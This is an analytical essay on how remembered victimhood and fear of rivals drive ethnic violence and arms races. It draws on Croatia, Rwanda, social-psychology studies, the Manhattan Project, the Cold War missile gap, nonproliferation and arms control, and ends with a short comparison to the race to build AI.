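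Between 1987 and 1990 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, ended the autonomy of Kosovo and Vojvodina, two of its provinces. In spring 1990 Croatia's government reclassified its Serbs from a constituent nation to a minority, asked them to swear loyalty and planned to replace Serbian policemen with Croats. That August, Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on cultural autonomy and guarded it with armed roadblocks. By October the Yugoslav army had begun impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces. The Croats hurried to arm. They declared independence in June 1991, and full-scale war followed within months.

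Several of these acts had an innocent explanation, since a new government might want police it could rely on and a nervous minority might want to protect its referendum. But Serbs who remembered the Ustashe had reason to fear Croatian police, and Croats who saw roadblocks and confiscated weapons had reason to expect an attack.

Serbia also had a preventive motive. It had inherited much of Yugoslavia's military equipment, but Croatia was slightly richer and seemed better at finding allies, so Serbia's advantage would probably shrink.

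Memory does not explain why the war began when it did, because Serbs and Croats had the same memories throughout the Cold War, when they lived together mostly in peace. Posen similarly argues that "age-old antipathies" cannot explain why some groups in the region fought and others did not. What changed was that the central government collapsed and politicians began to use the memories. Serbian propaganda, for instance, drew attention to Croatia's ties with Germany. *Fighting fear*, a study of Bosnia and Rwanda, argues that fear makes people easier to manipulate and that leaders create more of it to stay in power.

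Posen thought Russia and Ukraine had a better chance of peace than Yugoslavia, partly because their history was less terrifying, although he warned that Ukrainians might come to blame Russia for the famine of the early 1930s, which killed millions. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. These events do not refute his whole argument, because he had also warned that Ukraine's plan to give up its nuclear weapons could prove dangerous.

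They do count against the idea that the group with the worst memories of its neighbour will be the one to attack. Ukrainians remembered the famine, but Russia invaded. Vladimir Putin did appeal to a memory of victimhood, though. When he announced the 2022 invasion, he recalled that the Soviet Union had tried to avoid provoking Germany before 1941, and said Russia would not make that mistake again. Most large countries have some disaster in their past that a leader can use this way.

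### Rwanda

Before independence in 1962, a monarchy drawn from the Tutsi minority ruled Rwanda under Belgian control. A revolution overthrew it, put the Hutu majority in power and sent tens of thousands of Tutsi into exile. In October 1990 a mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), started a civil war to break the Hutu monopoly on power and let the exiles return. In April 1994 unknown assassins shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists seized power and, in about a hundred days, organised the killing of between 507,000 and 850,000 Tutsi and about 30,000 Hutu.

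In *Thinking About Genocide*, an extract from his book *When Victims Become Killers*, Mamdani (2014) calls the Rwandan genocide a "natives' genocide". He argues that colonial rule taught Hutu to see themselves as natives and Tutsi as privileged settlers, and that this division survived independence. The killers therefore believed they were clearing their country of a foreign threat. Mamdani thinks a small group planned the genocide but also needed support from ordinary people, because killing with machetes is slow and required hundreds of thousands of participants. McDoom (2012), in *The Psychology of Threat in Intergroup Conflict*, quotes Mamdani's conclusion that these people acted out of fear rather than greed or hatred.

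Calling the killers former victims is somewhat misleading. By 1994 Hutu governments had ruled for more than thirty years and excluded Tutsi from political life. Many of the killers were too young to have lived under Tutsi rule and knew of it mostly from what they had been taught. The RPF's soldiers could also claim to be victims, since many came from families that the revolution had driven out.

Karekezi, in *The Rwandan Genocide*, objects that Mamdani shows where the idea of natives and settlers came from, but not that it made anyone kill. Only one of the 22 interviews cited in Mamdani's book concerns the motives of ordinary killers. It is second-hand and points to economic and psychological motives instead. Karekezi also cites the political scientist René Lemarchand, who observed that radio propaganda about Tutsi "settlers" began in earnest only after the RPF's attack in 1990. The propaganda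 may therefore have been a response to the war rather than the continuation of an old story.

McDoom's evidence supports Lemarchand's point. He analysed transcripts of 55 days of broadcasts by the extremist radio station RTLM, from before and during the genocide. As the military threat grew, broadcasters referred more often to past Tutsi oppression of Hutu. They also increasingly treated all Tutsi as the enemy and accused reluctant Hutu of disloyalty. The new danger seems to have made memories of that oppression more important.

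McDoom argues that fear explains why Hutu turned against Tutsi, but not why particular people killed. Many of the Hutu he surveyed in 2003 had seen Tutsi as the enemy in 1994 but hurt nobody. He reports that nearly two-thirds of his respondents had committed no violence, though this isn't an estimate for the whole population because he deliberately included 104 perpetrators in his sample of 294. In his view, the president's assassination gave extremists the chance to take over the state, and their control of it turned hostility into genocide.

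The killers' own explanations are harder to interpret. The political scientist Scott Straus analysed the answers of 171 Rwandans and found that the most common reason they gave, by far, was to kill the Tutsi before the Tutsi killed the Hutu. This is what the theory predicts, but killers may also have given this reason because it sounds more sympathetic than wanting a neighbour's land. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii rejected ethnic fear as an explanation for why individuals killed, and emphasised their local ties instead.

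Some killers were afraid of their own side. A survivor from Ntarama, south of the capital, told Mamdani that the authorities made Hutu men kill their Tutsi wives to prove their loyalty. One man tried to refuse but gave in when they told him to choose between his wife's life and his own.

Dissent's *Making Genocide Thinkable* warns anyone explaining how genocide becomes thinkable to watch for the point where it begins to seem justifiable. The people who died inside Ntarama's church were women, children and old men, who threatened nobody.

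The survivors' side also attacked later. In 1996 Rwanda's new government, led by the former Tutsi rebels, sent troops into Zaire, where the defeated army and militias were launching raids from refugee camps. A United Nations report in 2010 found that these troops and their allies had probably killed tens of thousands of Hutu, many of them civilians. The raids were a real danger, so the government had reason to act against them even without the memory of genocide, but that memory may have made it less careful about whom it killed.

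### What reminders of past suffering do

In four experiments published in 2008, the psychologists Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe tested whether reminding people of past suffering changes how they see a present conflict. Jewish Canadians reminded of the Holocaust accepted less guilt for harm done to Palestinians than those given no reminder. The reminder seems to have worked by making them more inclined to blame the conflict on Palestinian terrorism. In another experiment, Jewish participants accepted less guilt after reading about the Holocaust than after reading about the Cambodian genocide. For other participants, it made no difference which genocide they read about.

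In a study from Wohl's doctoral research, 54 Jewish students in Calgary rated how guilty Israelis should feel on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 2.9 with a Holocaust reminder and 4.1 without one, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Willingness to forgive Palestinians was also lower with the reminder, at 2.7 compared with 4.2.

Wohl and Branscombe found a similar effect among Americans, who felt less guilty about harm done in Iraq after being reminded of the attacks of September 11th or of Pearl Harbor. Fear doesn't easily explain the Pearl Harbor result, since Japan's attack in 1941 was not evidence of how dangerous Iraq was. Remembering victimhood may therefore work partly by making people feel entitled to do things they would otherwise regret. But people who feel less guilty about an attack don't necessarily want to start one.

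Schori-Eyal, Klar and colleagues (2017), in *The Shadows of the Past*, came closer to measuring support for attacks. They asked 412 Jewish Israelis how strongly they saw their people as a perpetual victim, persecuted by one enemy after another. They also measured the opposite lesson people can draw from that history, a fear that their own group will become a victimiser. Participants then chose how large a missile to fire at a militant. The smallest had a 40% chance of killing him and would harm no civilians, while the largest was certain to kill him but might kill up to 20 civilians. People who believed in perpetual victimhood tended to accept more civilian deaths, and those who feared becoming victimisers tended to accept fewer.

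Schori-Eyal and colleagues found similar patterns in two smaller studies. In one, 149 people in Northern Ireland answered questions about forgiveness and reconciliation. In the other, 94 Israeli students arranged four violent incidents in the order they thought most likely, which showed who they assumed had started the fighting. In the table, a figure of 0.5 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the belief scored half a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

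| Outcome | Belief in perpetual victimhood | Fear of becoming a victimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to forgive and reconcile, Northern Ireland | −0.51 | 0.16 |
| Placing Palestinian attacks first | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| Saying that Israel usually starts the violence | −0.29 | 0.57 |

The Northern Irish study also measured competitive victimhood, the belief that one's own side has suffered more than the other. People who held this belief more strongly were less willing to forgive (−0.32). Belief in perpetual victimhood still mattered after the researchers controlled for competitive victimhood, so the two beliefs are probably distinct.

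These figures do not show that a sense of victimhood causes hostility. People who already dislike Palestinians may find it convenient to believe that their own group is a perpetual victim. Schori-Eyal and colleagues tried to induce a feeling of victimhood by having people read about several historical traumas, but they report in a footnote that this failed, both in this research and in unpublished studies. Wohl and Branscombe also relied on short reminders, so the failure is a reason for caution about their results, although the two teams measured different things.

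The memory can come from outside a person's own family. *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel* (Wayne, Damann and Fachter, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of Holocaust survivors. Family history made little difference to their attitudes towards other groups. A belief that Jews and Israelis as a people had been victims predicted those attitudes better, and it was widespread whatever a person's family had experienced. This fits the theory's second step, in which schools and politicians keep a memory alive.

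### When suffering makes people help

Suffering can also make people more generous, which the psychologists Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt call "altruism born of suffering". In one of their studies, students who had suffered from violence or natural disasters felt more sympathy for victims of the 2004 Asian tsunami than other students did, and were more willing to help them.

This sympathy may not extend to a current enemy. Wohl, in *The Multi-Generational Legacies of Victimization*, describes data showing that when the Holocaust was on their minds, Jews felt a duty to help the people of Darfur but not Palestinians. A chapter in *The Social Psychology of Good and Evil* (2016) suggests that the meaning people give to past suffering matters a great deal, particularly whether they think it gives them rights or obligations. The distinction between strangers and enemies is important for the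 theory about domination because a rival in an arms race is more like an enemy than a stranger in need.

How the original crime is described can also affect people's willingness to forgive. In another of Wohl's doctoral studies, 47 American Jews read about the Holocaust either as something Germans had done to Jews or as something humans had done to other humans. Those who read the second description were more willing to forgive present-day Germans (5.8 versus 4.5 on an eight-point scale). Wohl noted that the first description might simply have encouraged its readers to blame Germans.

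An enemy can sometimes build trust by acknowledging what the other side has suffered. In *Fostering Trust and Forgiveness Through the Acknowledgment of Others' Past Victimization*, Andrighetto, Halabi and Nadler showed Israeli Jews messages in which Palestinian leaders acknowledged Jewish suffering, and found that this increased trust. Such messages are easy to send, so a government might reasonably doubt them in a real crisis.

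### How often remembered harm leads to violence

Researchers who study only wars and massacres cannot tell how dangerous the memory of an earlier massacre is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring groups, 800 pairs remember a massacre. Eight of those 800 go to war, and so do two of the other 200. The rate is 1% either way, so the memory makes no difference. Someone who looked only at the ten wars would find that 80% of them followed a remembered massacre, and might wrongly conclude that such memories cause war.

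In their 1998 review *Ethnic and Nationalist Violence*, Rogers Brubaker and David Laitin warn that research on ethnic violence has often paid too little attention to peaceful cases. They also criticise writers who treat violence simply as a high degree of conflict. Two groups can dislike and distrust each other for generations without fighting, so the causes of their distrust may not explain why a war starts.

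Ethnic violence is rare compared with the opportunities for it. In a 1996 article, Fearon and Laitin compared the number of violent incidents in African countries from 1960 to 1979 with the number of pairs of groups that might have fought. In any given year, fewer than one pair in a thousand fought.

Fearon and Laitin suggested two ways groups keep the peace. Each group may punish its own troublemakers, so that the other has no need to retaliate. Or people may behave well because they know that a single crime could lead to revenge against their whole group. In the second case, fear of the other group prevents violence as long as nobody sets off the revenge.

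*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) later found that, after accounting for income, more ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to suffer serious civil violence. This is weaker evidence about victimhood, because a diverse country may have no history of massacres. The rarity of violence also doesn't prove that memories of massacres are harmless. A memory that raised the yearly chance of fighting from one in 2,000 to one in 200 would be a powerful cause, but nearly every group with that memory would still be at peace in any given year.

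Western Europe after 1945 is probably the best-known case of former victims who did not attack. German armies had invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940, and French governments at first tried to keep Germany weak. But in 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a common authority, which would make it hard for either country to prepare for war against the other. It helped that West Germany had no army until 1955, that Allied troops were stationed there, and that both countries were more worried about the Soviet Union.

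In South Africa, many white people feared revenge when the Black majority won power in 1994, but no campaign of revenge followed. The negotiated settlement gave the former ruling party a place in the first government, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty to people who fully confessed to political crimes. Some distrust persisted, and McDoom lists Black and Afrikaner South Africans among groups that remain polarised without fighting.

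People in France and South Africa remembered the harm but had much less reason to expect it again. Allied troops were stationed in West Germany, and Black South Africans had elected their own government. But in Croatia and Rwanda, the state was collapsing or at war. Former victims therefore seem more likely to attack when they are in present danger than when they only remember past harm.

But this explanation is circular if our only evidence that a group felt safe is that it did not attack. McDoom avoided this problem by comparing the north of Rwanda, near the front line, with the south, and the period before the genocide with the period during it. The level of danger in each place and period was known independently of what people said about Tutsi.

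### China's century of humiliation

Chinese schools teach that the country suffered a "century of humiliation", from the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. Britain, Japan and other powers repeatedly defeated China, took territory and imposed unequal treaties. The political scientist Zheng Wang argues in *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012) that the Communist Party made this history a much larger part of education after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 because it needed a new source of legitimacy. Chinese leaders often conclude from this history that a backward country will be beaten, and use that lesson to argue for scientific and military strength.

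This is good evidence that the state keeps a memory of victimhood alive and connects it with technology, but much weaker evidence that the memory determines policy. Leaders who wanted advanced technology for economic growth or prestige could use the same history to make their plans popular. A government with no memory of defeat could also have written China's 2017 AI plan, and American leaders, who have no comparable history of defeat, talk about winning even more openly.

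The history of humiliation can also support two different aims. A government that wants to be too strong to invade may only be seeking security, while one that wants to recover its former rank may have larger ambitions. Since October 2022, American restrictions on sales of advanced chips have given China a reason to make its own, regardless of how its leaders view the Opium Wars.

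## When fear led states to race for nuclear weapons and when it did not

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build them first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that fission might make a new kind of bomb possible. Their fear was reasonable. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* points out that German industry was good enough to produce the war's first jet fighters, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles.

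Some German scientists were making the same argument to their own government. In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck told the War Office in Berlin that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage".

But Germany hardly raced. By mid-1941 its researchers had become pessimistic about building a nuclear weapon. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard that a bomb would take years even with full support, and in June 1942 the government cut the work back. The Nuclear Museum quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's recollection that nobody gave orders to build a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. Germany spent about 10 million marks on uranium research during the war and 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion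 dollars.

Popp and colleagues disagree sharply with the historian Mark Walker, who thinks the German scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed. Both sides accept that the German state never attempted the enormous industrial effort a bomb required. Its small programme still had very large effects. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so much on a futuristic weapon without credible reports of German work, or that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American example.

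### What the Allies knew, and when

In 1942, British intelligence noticed that German journals had begun to print fission papers from 1940 and 1941 that the authorities had previously kept secret, according to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account. This suggested that Berlin no longer thought the subject worth hiding. But the Allies also knew that Germany had plenty of uranium and was very interested in heavy water, which some reactors need, so the evidence was mixed.

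Better evidence of Germany's progress came from Strasbourg. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how an American intelligence unit called Alsos entered the city on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. The physicists revealed little, but their letters and papers, which were full of professional gossip, showed that the Germans had only recently begun serious work on a reactor and had not separated any useful amount of the uranium a bomb needs. Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

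Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, was so sure of this that he told Dwight Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could take another two years to win the war if it had to. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was more cautious and reported only that the Germans were behind. The last doubts ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

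| Date | Germany | What the Allies knew | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | The government cuts back uranium research | Mostly rumours | The army is about to take over the project |
| Late November 1944 | No working reactor | Papers from Strasbourg show only research | One of three large plutonium reactors has started |
| April 1945 | Still no working reactor | Troops have captured most of the uranium | All three reactors have started |
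| July 1945 | Germany has surrendered | No German threat remains | First test explosion |

### Why the work went on

Effort did not fall after the Strasbourg findings, even though it should have if fear of a German bomb drove the project. Two of the three plutonium reactors started up in the following three months, and a huge uranium plant in Tennessee took in its first gas in January 1945. The project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, but many of those people were building the factories, so the later decline doesn't mean that interest in the bomb had faded.

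One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, did what the theory predicts. He had come to Los Alamos with the British team and had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave once it was evident that the Germans had given up, and that he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying for the Soviets. They conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

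Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared that saying so would hurt their careers. These were the scientists who worried about such things, but Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide what to do with their work.

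The government's reasons had changed too, or had never been quite what the scientists thought. In March 1944, Rotblat heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. "Subdue" sounds more like ambition than fear, but Rotblat was not certain of the exact words, and a general's dinner conversation isn't government policy. The remark also shows why the theory is hard to test. A defender can say that fear of Germany gave way to fear of the Soviet Union, so the threat never really receded. This may be true, but if any new rival can count as the threat, continued work on the bomb could never count against the theory.

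Finishing a project can be rational even after most of the danger has passed. Suppose building a bomb costs 5 units and a German monopoly would do 100 units of harm, which an American bomb would prevent. Building is worthwhile if the chance of a German monopoly is above 5%. Once the project has spent 4 of the 5 units, finishing costs only 1 more, so a 1% chance is enough. A fall in that chance from 20% to 2% would be no reason to stop. This could explain why cautious officials carried on through the winter of 1944, but not why they continued after April 1945, when the chance was practically zero.

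The Manhattan Project supports the claim that fear can start a race, but it is poor evidence that a race ends when the fear ends. By 1945, the war with Japan, concern about the Soviet Union, the money already spent and curiosity were each enough reason for someone on the project to keep working.

The Soviet Union did respond, as the theory's last step predicts. It had a small programme during the war, expanded it greatly after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in August 1949, with much help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. American intelligence had not expected a test before 1953. Houghton blames the government for dismantling its wartime atomic intelligence service and rebuilding it without urgency. Less than a decade earlier, the United States had made the opposite mistake by overestimating Germany, which was not racing to build a bomb.

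### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

The next two errors were overestimates. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviets flew what seem to have been the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Since some aircraft are always under repair, analysts assumed the Soviets might have forty, and then overestimated how quickly Soviet factories were producing more. This became known as the bomber gap.

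The missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising the president, warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

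| What analysts predicted | When they predicted it | Number predicted | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers in 1959 | 1957 | 250–450 | 93 Bisons ever built |
| Heavy bombers in 1959 | 1958 | 100–150 | 93 Bisons ever built |
| ICBMs in mid-1961 | Early 1960 | 140–200 | 4 launchers |

The bomber forecasts come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which the president's son wrote for a White House colleague. They include tankers and a second type of bomber, the Bear, so the comparison with Bisons is only rough. The missile figure is firmer. According to an intelligence estimate from a few years later, which the State Department has published, the Soviets deployed their first ICBM at only four launchers, all in one place. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

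These were fears of being dominated, not just of falling behind in numbers. A *National Intelligence Estimate* considered whether Soviet leaders might think they could gain enough of an advantage in 1961 to "impose their will" on the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, shared the fear. Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?* that Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

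Ellsberg learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, and concluded that Khrushchev could not have been planning to conquer the world, because he had passed up his one chance to disarm the United States. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the small number may have had a technical cause. Another *National Intelligence Estimate* from the State Department's collection gives this explanation. The first Soviet missile worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so around 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build a few and wait for a better model. By mid-1964 the Americans thought the Soviets had more than 200 launchers, so the hundreds of missiles Washington had feared did arrive, about three years later than expected.

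### What the United States built

Between 1954 and 1957 the United States expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft. Belfield attributes this to the bomber gap, but better information had some effect. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bison bombers. The White House then turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers. It could not tell Congress why without revealing the flights, so the public argument continued for some time after the government knew the truth.

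Better information did much less to slow the missile programme. In September 1961, according to Weapons and Warfare, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs to between 10 and 25. President John F. Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a fleet of missile submarines.

Belfield's suggestion that the missile gap scare may have brought the age of ICBMs forward by about five years is probably an overestimate. His chronology includes a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet one, so the American programme was well under way before anyone spoke of a missile gap. The scare is more likely to have affected how many missiles the United States built than whether it built them.

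Correcting the error also had a downside. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev learned from it that his bluff had failed and that the Americans knew how weak he was. Belfield, following Ellsberg, suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev had announced the largest nuclear test in history several days before Gilpatric spoke, although Belfield treats the test, which took place nine days after the speech, as a direct reply. The link with Cuba is more plausible, because putting medium-range missiles there was a quick way to make up for a shortage of long-range ones.

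### Who gains from a frightening estimate

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains why countries often exaggerate foreign threats. A small, well-organised group profits from an arms programme, while the cost is spread across so many people that they hardly notice it. A missile contract worth $1 billion might bring $100,000 each to 10,000 people in one industry and cost each of 100 million taxpayers $10. The 10,000 have a strong reason to describe the enemy as dangerous, and few taxpayers will check whether the description is accurate.

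Snyder adds that such groups form coalitions, in which each backs the others' programmes in return for support for its own. The country can end up with more weapons and more enemies than any one group wanted. Leaders may also come to believe their own propaganda, or find that voters believe it and will not let them change course.

Several parties stood to gain from fear of a missile gap. The Air Force would get the missiles and the money, and aerospace companies would build them. Kennedy, then a senator, used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and Belfield notes that it is still unclear how far he believed in it. Khrushchev also benefited for a while, because boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" gave him the prestige of a large arsenal without the expense of building one. The most alarmist people in each country were thus supplying evidence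 to their counterparts in the other.

It is harder to say that anyone lied. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's collection, Army and Navy intelligence dissented from the higher missile projections. They were closer to the truth, but they also had an interest in the lower number because their services competed with the Air Force for money. Each service may simply have been more convinced by the estimate that suited it. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concedes that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it, though the CIA had an interest in that conclusion.

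Secrecy made the error harder to correct, because few of the people who might have challenged it could see the evidence. Ellsberg later thought his security clearance had harmed his judgment, because reading secret reports made him feel better informed than the public when he was in fact more misinformed.

Threat inflation means that fear and profit can both cause the same race. Ellsberg was sincerely afraid and would have worked at RAND without pay, but his fear came partly from the estimates of an organisation that wanted missiles.

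Belfield's examples are also selective, as one reader pointed out. He chose cases in which Americans overestimated a rival and only briefly mentioned cases in which they underestimated one, such as the first Soviet bomb. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake is more common. He also thinks the scientists were arguably right to start the Manhattan Project, given what they knew. His more useful criticism is that nobody stopped when better information arrived.

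### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Partly because Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people.

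The Americans may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological programme. If he is right, the deception was meant to make the Soviet Union waste money, but it also helped to produce a very dangerous arsenal.

Fear was probably not the only reason for the expansion. The convention had no inspections, so a government that only wanted an advantage would also have cheated. Belfield also says that Soviet scientists, officers and factory managers whose jobs depended on the programme lobbied to enlarge it. Nixon had closed the equivalent American organisations, so nobody in Washington had the same stake in restarting the work.

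Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he visited the suspected sites in December 1991. He found no evidence of one and soon left his job. Like Rotblat, he stopped when he learned that the threat wasn't real, but he had worked on biological weapons for more than fifteen years before he was allowed to inspect the sites.

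### Why most states did not build the bomb

A history of only the states that raced for nuclear weapons leaves out most of the states that could have. By most counts, about thirty countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons. That number is slightly uncertain, because some "explorations" were little more than a few scientists writing a report, and others may still be secret. Ten countries succeeded: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons but handed them over. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, so nine countries have nuclear weapons today. That is far fewer than people feared in 1963, when Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

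Fear explains much of why some states built nuclear weapons. The United States feared Germany, the Soviet Union feared the United States, China feared the United States and later also the Soviet Union, India feared China, and Pakistan feared India. Prestige mattered too. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, said in 1946 that he wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it, after his American counterpart had talked down to him.

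But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had at least as much reason as India to fear China, and none has built a bomb. All three could rely to some extent on American protection. Such protection can reassure a state, and the threat of losing it can also deter that state from building a bomb. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division of its troops, and gave it up when Washington made clear that the whole alliance was at risk. An American promise of protection was not enough for France, which built its own bomb partly because its leaders doubted that any American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

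Inspections have helped where two rivals each mainly needed to know what the other was doing. Argentina and Brazil both secretly developed ways to enrich uranium under military governments. After civilians took over, they opened their plants to each other and in 1991 set up a joint agency to inspect them. This was an easier case than most, because the two countries had not fought a war against each other since the 1850s. In Iraq, by contrast, Saddam Hussein's government ran a large secret programme during the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

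Cost discouraged some countries. By the end of World War II, the uranium plants in Tennessee were using close to 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States. Sweden studied building a bomb for two decades, but its armed forces realized that it would use up the money for aircraft and ships, and the government dropped the idea in the 1960s. Cost can't be the main explanation everywhere, because Japan and Germany could easily have paid for a bomb and North Korea, which is very poor, built one.

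Norms are the hardest cause to measure. In the 1950s many people regarded nuclear weapons as a normal part of a modern army. After most countries had promised not to acquire them, starting a weapons programme began to look like outlaw behaviour. But governments that have other reasons not to want the bomb will also praise the norm, so their speeches are weak evidence that it restrained them.

South Africa may be the best example of a state that stopped when the threat receded. It built its bombs while Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola, and President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw. But as the political scientist Scott Sagan noted in a 1996 article, the white government also knew that it might soon lose power and may not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress. Both explanations predict the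 same decision at the same time, so the timing doesn't show which is right.

The record therefore contradicts any strong claim that fear makes states race for nuclear weapons. Many frightened states chose cheaper or safer options instead. The record also shows that restraint has to be maintained. Ukraine gave up its inherited nuclear weapons in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Other governments will probably want more than signed assurances before they agree to go without nuclear weapons.

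### From the Baruch Plan to arms control

The United States once offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards. The authority could inspect any country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

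Moscow proposed the opposite order. Everyone would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, which only the Americans had, and discuss controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the Americans then refused to give them up, the Soviet Union would be at their mercy. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would disarm and then have to hope that Stalin let the inspectors in. Both sides faced a commitment problem, because each was being asked to expose itself first and could not make the other keep its side of the deal.

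The talks faced obstacles besides mistrust. Stalin had already ordered a bomb and had spies who could help him build it, and the Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Belfield cites research that blames both Stalin's paranoia and a lack of American interest. He wonders whether controls would have had a better chance if nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953. Perhaps they would, but a later American president might have been less willing to offer them.

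Later agreements required less. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the others promised not to build any and accepted inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but almost every other country is a member. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of their missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now.

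These treaties capped the nuclear race between the superpowers only after each side could already destroy the other, when neither had to fear being disarmed by a small violation. They also depended on satellite photographs, the same kind that had ended the missile gap, to count missile silos without anyone's permission. The United States later left the treaties on missile defence and on medium-range missiles, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

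### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear record shows that clever and well-meaning people can be wrong about whether a rival is racing. Belfield wrote his essay because he worried that AI researchers would repeat Szilard's mistake by supporting a crash programme to beat a Chinese project that might not exist. Some later warnings about China may be similarly exaggerated. Belfield recommends collecting evidence first, for instance by watching whether a rival's leading researchers stop publishing.

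But AI companies got started without a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. The Manhattan Project had no customers and depended on government money. Belfield suggested in 2022 that a national sprint towards AGI might cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, or about $84 billion. In 2025 the largest American technology companies together invested several times that much, mostly in data centres, without a national project. They expect to make money from AI whether or not China is racing, so proof that China had stopped would remove only one of their reasons to continue.

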